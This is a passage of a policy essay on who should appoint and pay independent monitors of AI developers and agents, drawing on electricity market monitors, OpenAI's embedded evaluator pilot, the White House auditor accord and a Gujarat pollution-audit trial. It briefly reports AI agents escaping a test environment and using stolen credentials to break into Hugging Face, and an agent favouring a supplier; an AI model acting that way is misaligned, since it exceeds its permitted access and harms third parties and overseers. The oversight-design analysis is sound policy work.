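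In December 2024, PJM asked FERC to accept a revised contract with Monitoring Analytics, the *Market Monitoring Services Agreement* (2024), and the firm supported the request. Less than two years later, the firm publicly opposed its client's plan for a capacity auction in December 2026, one of PJM's most important decisions that year. In 2007, by contrast, a dispute with managers over his analysis had led Bowring to appear before a PJM committee without the slides he had prepared. The separate firm and the protection against dismissal probably made open disagreement easier, although FERC's rules for all monitors had also become stricter in the meantime.

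The new regional market organization in the western states plans to share oversight of California's monitor with CAISO. This would give the other states some assurance that the monitor does not work only for California. It would also make it harder for one organization's managers to suppress criticism, as long as the monitor could speak directly to the other organization.

Shared oversight could also give the monitor conflicting instructions, or leave each board expecting the other to defend the monitor's budget. Having two superiors did not protect Bowring in 2007, because one of them was PJM's president. The western plan would avoid that mistake if managers from both organizations stayed out of the monitor's pay, budget and performance reviews. The two boards would also need to agree in advance on who can dismiss the director. If either board could do it alone, the monitor would have to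 please both, so it would be safer to require both boards to agree and FERC to review the decision before it took effect.

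## Who would appoint and pay a monitor of AI agents

Electricity monitors have a legal right to the market operator's data, even where their jobs are insecure. Outside evaluators of AI systems have no such right and work by agreement with the developer, which decides what they may see and for how long.

### Access by agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

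Evaluators have good reason to want earlier access to models. Until recently, they often received a model shortly before its release. In one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. METR's 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, which is evidence that outside access can be useful.

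OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations that will work inside the company: Apollo, METR, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement:

- Its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may also read selected tests and a large number of past transcripts.
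- They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI must approve each member of the team.
- OpenAI pays no fee, but it covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a workspace.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request the removal of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.
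- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings and can hear disputes.

The last term resembles the electricity rule that a monitor reports to the board. The ban on publishing results about internal models is more worrying. If dangerous behavior can appear long before release, as Apollo argues, some of the most important findings may never reach the public.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. The terms also let Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will set its own priorities within one large training run that OpenAI has selected. Goodfire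 will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it does not fulfill Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. A short pilot is still a sensible start, because both sides can solve security problems before the evaluators get more access. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

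OpenAI has also published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles give the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it protects only the company when a finding is merely embarrassing.

### The auditors in the White House accord

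On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
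4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The White House said each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

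Each company hires its own auditor. The White House has apparently not said who qualifies, which records an auditor may demand, whether it must publish anything, or what happens if a company dismisses its auditor. A company that hired an accounting firm on December 30 to review its paperwork for two weeks would therefore meet the deadline, as would one that gave a technical team access for a year. OpenAI says it is fulfilling the accord partly through its four assessors.

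Breaking the accord also carries no penalty, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. But the accord has produced dates within about two months, much faster than legislation would have. Its text also leaves open turning the commitments into law, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

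Even a rigorous auditor would have a narrower job than a market monitor. It would assess a developer's controls, whereas a monitor would also look at what agents do to prices, sellers and other people's systems. Under the accord, findings go to the company's board, and there is no equivalent of a referral to FERC.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had asked METR to examine independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact.

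The three published a letter on October 8. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, report both sides:

| | What they said |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said, but not in writing, that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job" |
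| Wang | The stated reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang had asked the IT staff to remove it |
| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
| OpenAI | An investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" |

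OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini's questions, and it has not published its evidence, so an outsider can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, including in conversations with an evaluator. But if the limits on what employees may share are unclear, a cautious employee will tell the evaluator as little as possible.

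The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which it included in its November program. It is harder to judge whether auditors are getting much less access, because the access is narrower than Altman promised, but Apollo and Transluce will see internal material that outsiders rarely saw before.

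Electricity monitors have a right of access to the operator's staff. Giving AI evaluators a similar right would require a written rule on what employees may share, and protection for anyone who follows it. A company could also be required to explain its reasons to the board committee before dismissing an evaluator's main contact during an investigation. The company could still punish a real leak, but managers would not decide alone which conversations were leaks.

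### Private verifiers that developers choose

Several proposals would give outside evaluators a legal footing. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Fathom, a non-profit, has turned a related idea by the policy writer Dean Ball into a model law. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the system, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, licensed verifiers work out how to test for them, and developers that pass earn a seal of approval. A state could also give these developers some protection from lawsuits.

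The best argument for competing verifiers is that they could recruit specialists and update their tests as the technology changes. Governments understand advanced models less well than the companies that build them, and fixed rules go out of date.

Legislators have begun to adopt the idea, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, and Virginia has ordered a study. A California bill, SB 813, failed.

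The institute's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. This can weaken standards even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers would rate the same model's risk at 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13, where 10 is the highest acceptable level. Three would reject the model. But a developer that knows their reputations will hire the one likely to rate it 8, and the strictest firms will lose business until they loosen their standards or close.

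Fathom proposes that the government withdraw the license of any verifier that loses its independence. To do that, officials would have to notice that a verifier was too lenient, which takes some of the expertise that the proposal assumes governments lack. Certification would also be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to seek it. The FRONTIER Act would at least remove that choice for the largest companies.

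The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have more reason to be strict than a verifier that collects its fee either way. However, if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $20 billion. Insurance also does little about small, widespread losses. The hotel group whose agent overpaid one supplier, for example, would probably never file a claim.

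### Government examiners and an industry body

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is a good argument for using government staff. An examiner with legal powers doesn't need the company's permission to return, has no contract to lose, and could compare several developers' records. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and is too close to it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

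The UK AI Security Institute already employs staff who test the most capable models, which weakens the usual objection to a government monitor, that governments can't attract the right people. Political pressure is a more serious problem. Governments buy AI systems and want their own countries' companies to succeed, and Trump has said the companies should police themselves. Agents' logs also contain private messages, and many people would object more to a government reading them than to a non-profit doing so.

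Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and suggested copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, but a broker that deals with the public generally has to join and can't pick a more lenient rival. FINRA also answers to the federal securities regulator. If an AI version had no similar regulator above it, the companies would control their own examiner.

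### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experimental evidence on who should choose an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial of a different system, conducted with the regulator.

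The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

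Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. This matters more than the honest reports because it means better auditing changed what the plants did.

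The main lesson is that an auditor whose next job depends on the company it audits will tend to report what the company wants, and this probably applies to AI too. But the treated plants got all the changes together, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Someone who copied only the central pool and let developers keep choosing their auditors could not count on the same results.

Random assignment would also be weaker for AI. An auditor assigned among hundreds of factories may never see the same one again, but with six developers and four evaluators, each evaluator would soon return to a company it had criticized. Evaluators may also need months to learn a developer's systems, so frequent rotation would waste much of that work. A fixed term of perhaps three years, with the regulator choosing the successor, would be more practical.

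Repeat checks are also harder for AI agents. Soot has a numerical limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether an agent deceived a customer. A regulator could still give both evaluators the same 200 logs without telling either what the other had concluded. They would normally disagree on a few borderline cases, but an evaluator that cleared 30 cases the other considered serious would need to explain why.

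In Gujarat, factories could put pressure on auditors because they controlled the auditors' fees. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI controls its access, so paying auditors from a central pool would not solve that problem. The AI equivalent of the pool would be a right of access granted by someone other than the developer. The Gujarat factories also faced a regulator that could punish them, while no penalty has been announced for companies that ignore an auditor under the White House accord.

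### A monitor chosen by a regulator and funded by a levy

The Gujarat results support having a regulator appoint the monitor and the industry pay for it through a compulsory charge. Developers could then neither choose a lenient firm nor cut the monitor's budget after a critical report. The monitor could still be a private organization with specialist staff, which would keep much of the advantage of Fathom's plan.

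The main objection is that the monitor would depend on the regulator instead. A government that wanted faster AI development could appoint a compliant firm, and one that wanted to punish a particular company could appoint a hostile one. Fixed terms and requiring public reasons for any dismissal would help, as they do for electricity monitors. The proposal also needs a regulator with authority over AI agents in general, which the United States does not have. Until it does, a developer could let an outside panel choose its evaluator and promise the evaluator several years of access in a contract the developer can't end alone.

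### Conflicts of interest among evaluators

The monitor's staff need conflict-of-interest rules, whoever appoints the monitor. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published a standard, AEF-1, meant to secure evaluators' independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. Comparing those rules with FERC's ethics rules for electricity market monitors shows where AI evaluators need stricter ones.

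FERC's rules cover monitors' staff who are looking for a job with a power company, but Bak-Coleman says the check in AEF-1 misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting. The risk is greater in AI because a developer may offer an evaluator several times their salary. OpenAI's program has provisions for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods. It seems reasonable to bar evaluators from joining a company for a year or so after they evaluate it. A much longer ban would deter the people who understand these systems best, many of whom have worked for a developer or might want to.

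A monitor of AI agents would also need FERC's ban on financial interests, because former employees of AI developers may still own stock. If someone holds $2 million in shares and a critical report would lower their value by 5%, publishing it would cost that person $100,000. Someone who owns shares in a rival could be tempted to publish criticism for financial gain. The ban would need an exception for broad investment funds, because ordinary pension funds own shares in Google and Nvidia.

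Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Donors to evaluators may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. FERC's rules hardly address donors because electricity monitors are funded by fees from the market operator, and a levy would reduce AI evaluators' need for donations too. A developer might also try to buy an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A monitor's contract should rule out such a sale during the work and for some time afterward.

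METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Disclosure helps, but a person with a close friend or partner on the team under review should not work on that case. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put much money and effort into AI safety. No ethics rule can require staff to have no opinions about AI risk. Publishing methods and having a second team repeat part of the work are better protection against bias in either direction.

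Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop developers from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Transluce's planned 2027 follow-up shows how this could happen, because OpenAI will help decide the follow-up's scope before or soon after it reads the first report. Transluce may well report just as frankly, but an electricity monitor with a six-year contract and a legal right to data doesn't have to resist that pressure every few weeks.

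A monitor of AI agents may come to depend on a model made by the company it is evaluating, a problem electricity monitors don't have. The monitor needs AI to read millions of logs, and that company may have the best model for the job. The company could withdraw the model, and the model might overlook faults it shares with the agents under review. Using a rival's model avoids both problems but could send one company's secrets to another. The safest choice is probably to screen logs routinely with an open-weight model on the monitor's own computers, then remove confidential details from doubtful cases and send them to a second model from a different developer.

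### What a levy might cost

PJM's outside monitor had a first budget of about $9.3 million in 2008, or roughly $14 million at today's prices. That figure is a useful starting point for estimating the cost of analysts and reports. A monitor of AI agents would also have to pay for automated checks and for people to review the alerts.

The earlier example had 10 million agent runs a day, or 3.65 billion a year. If each run uses 50 cents of computing, checks that add 1% to that cost, as Anthropic's do, come to half a cent per run. With a good second test, about 60 people could review the alerts. These figures are assumptions, except for PJM's budget and the 1%.

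| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts, data and reports | PJM's monitor, adjusted for inflation | $14 million |
| Automated checks | 3.65 billion runs × $0.005 | $18 million |
| People reviewing alerts | 60 × $200,000 | $12 million |
| Total | | $44 million |

The levy would be about 1.2 cents per run. For the hotel group's agent, which places about 2,000 orders a year, that would come to $24 a year. By comparison, favoritism toward one supplier cost the group $4,050 in three months.

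PJM's monitor gets its data in one place, so its budget may be a poor guide to the cost of monitoring AI agents. If analysts and data cost ten times as much, the levy would rise to 4.7 cents per run. Reviewing false alarms could cost even more. Without the second test, the monitor would need about 2,100 reviewers, costing $420 million a year in total, and the levy would be more than 12 cents.

A flat charge per run would be unfair, because an agent that orders soap uses far less computing than one that writes software for a day. A percentage of what deployers pay to run their agents would be fairer, and developers could easily collect it. Deployers would bear much of the cost, just as electricity customers pay for their monitors. The regulator should set the budget for several years at a time and publish the reasons for any increase, since a monitor with guaranteed income might otherwise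 ask for more than it needs.

### Who pays for agents on open-weight models

A developer that releases an open-weight model may earn nothing when someone else runs an agent on it. The developer also doesn't know how many runs there are, so it couldn't be charged a levy on each one. A large fee for publishing a model would mainly deter universities and small companies. If agents that run on open-weight models were exempt, users of commercial models would pay for monitoring all agents. At a cent or so per run, few people would switch to an open-weight model just to avoid the levy, but the largest deployers might.

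Cloud companies could collect the charge from customers who rent computers to run agents. The companies would need a way to tell agents from other software, and they couldn't charge for agents run on private hardware.

Marketplaces and payment networks could collect a charge to fund the monitor from any agent that buys something, whatever model it runs on. The charge should be a percentage, because some agents pay a fraction of a cent to read a webpage, and a flat charge of 1.2 cents would exceed the price of the page. At 0.01%, a café owner's agent buying $1,400 worth of chairs would pay 14 cents. Agents that passed for humans or never bought anything would escape the charge.

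Splitting the cost by type of monitoring is probably fairest. Developers and cloud companies would pay for examining the agents they run, and marketplaces and payment networks would pay for monitoring transactions. Public money would have to cover the rest, such as investigating an open-weight agent that breaks into a company's systems from a private computer, because whoever runs it is unlikely to pay a levy.
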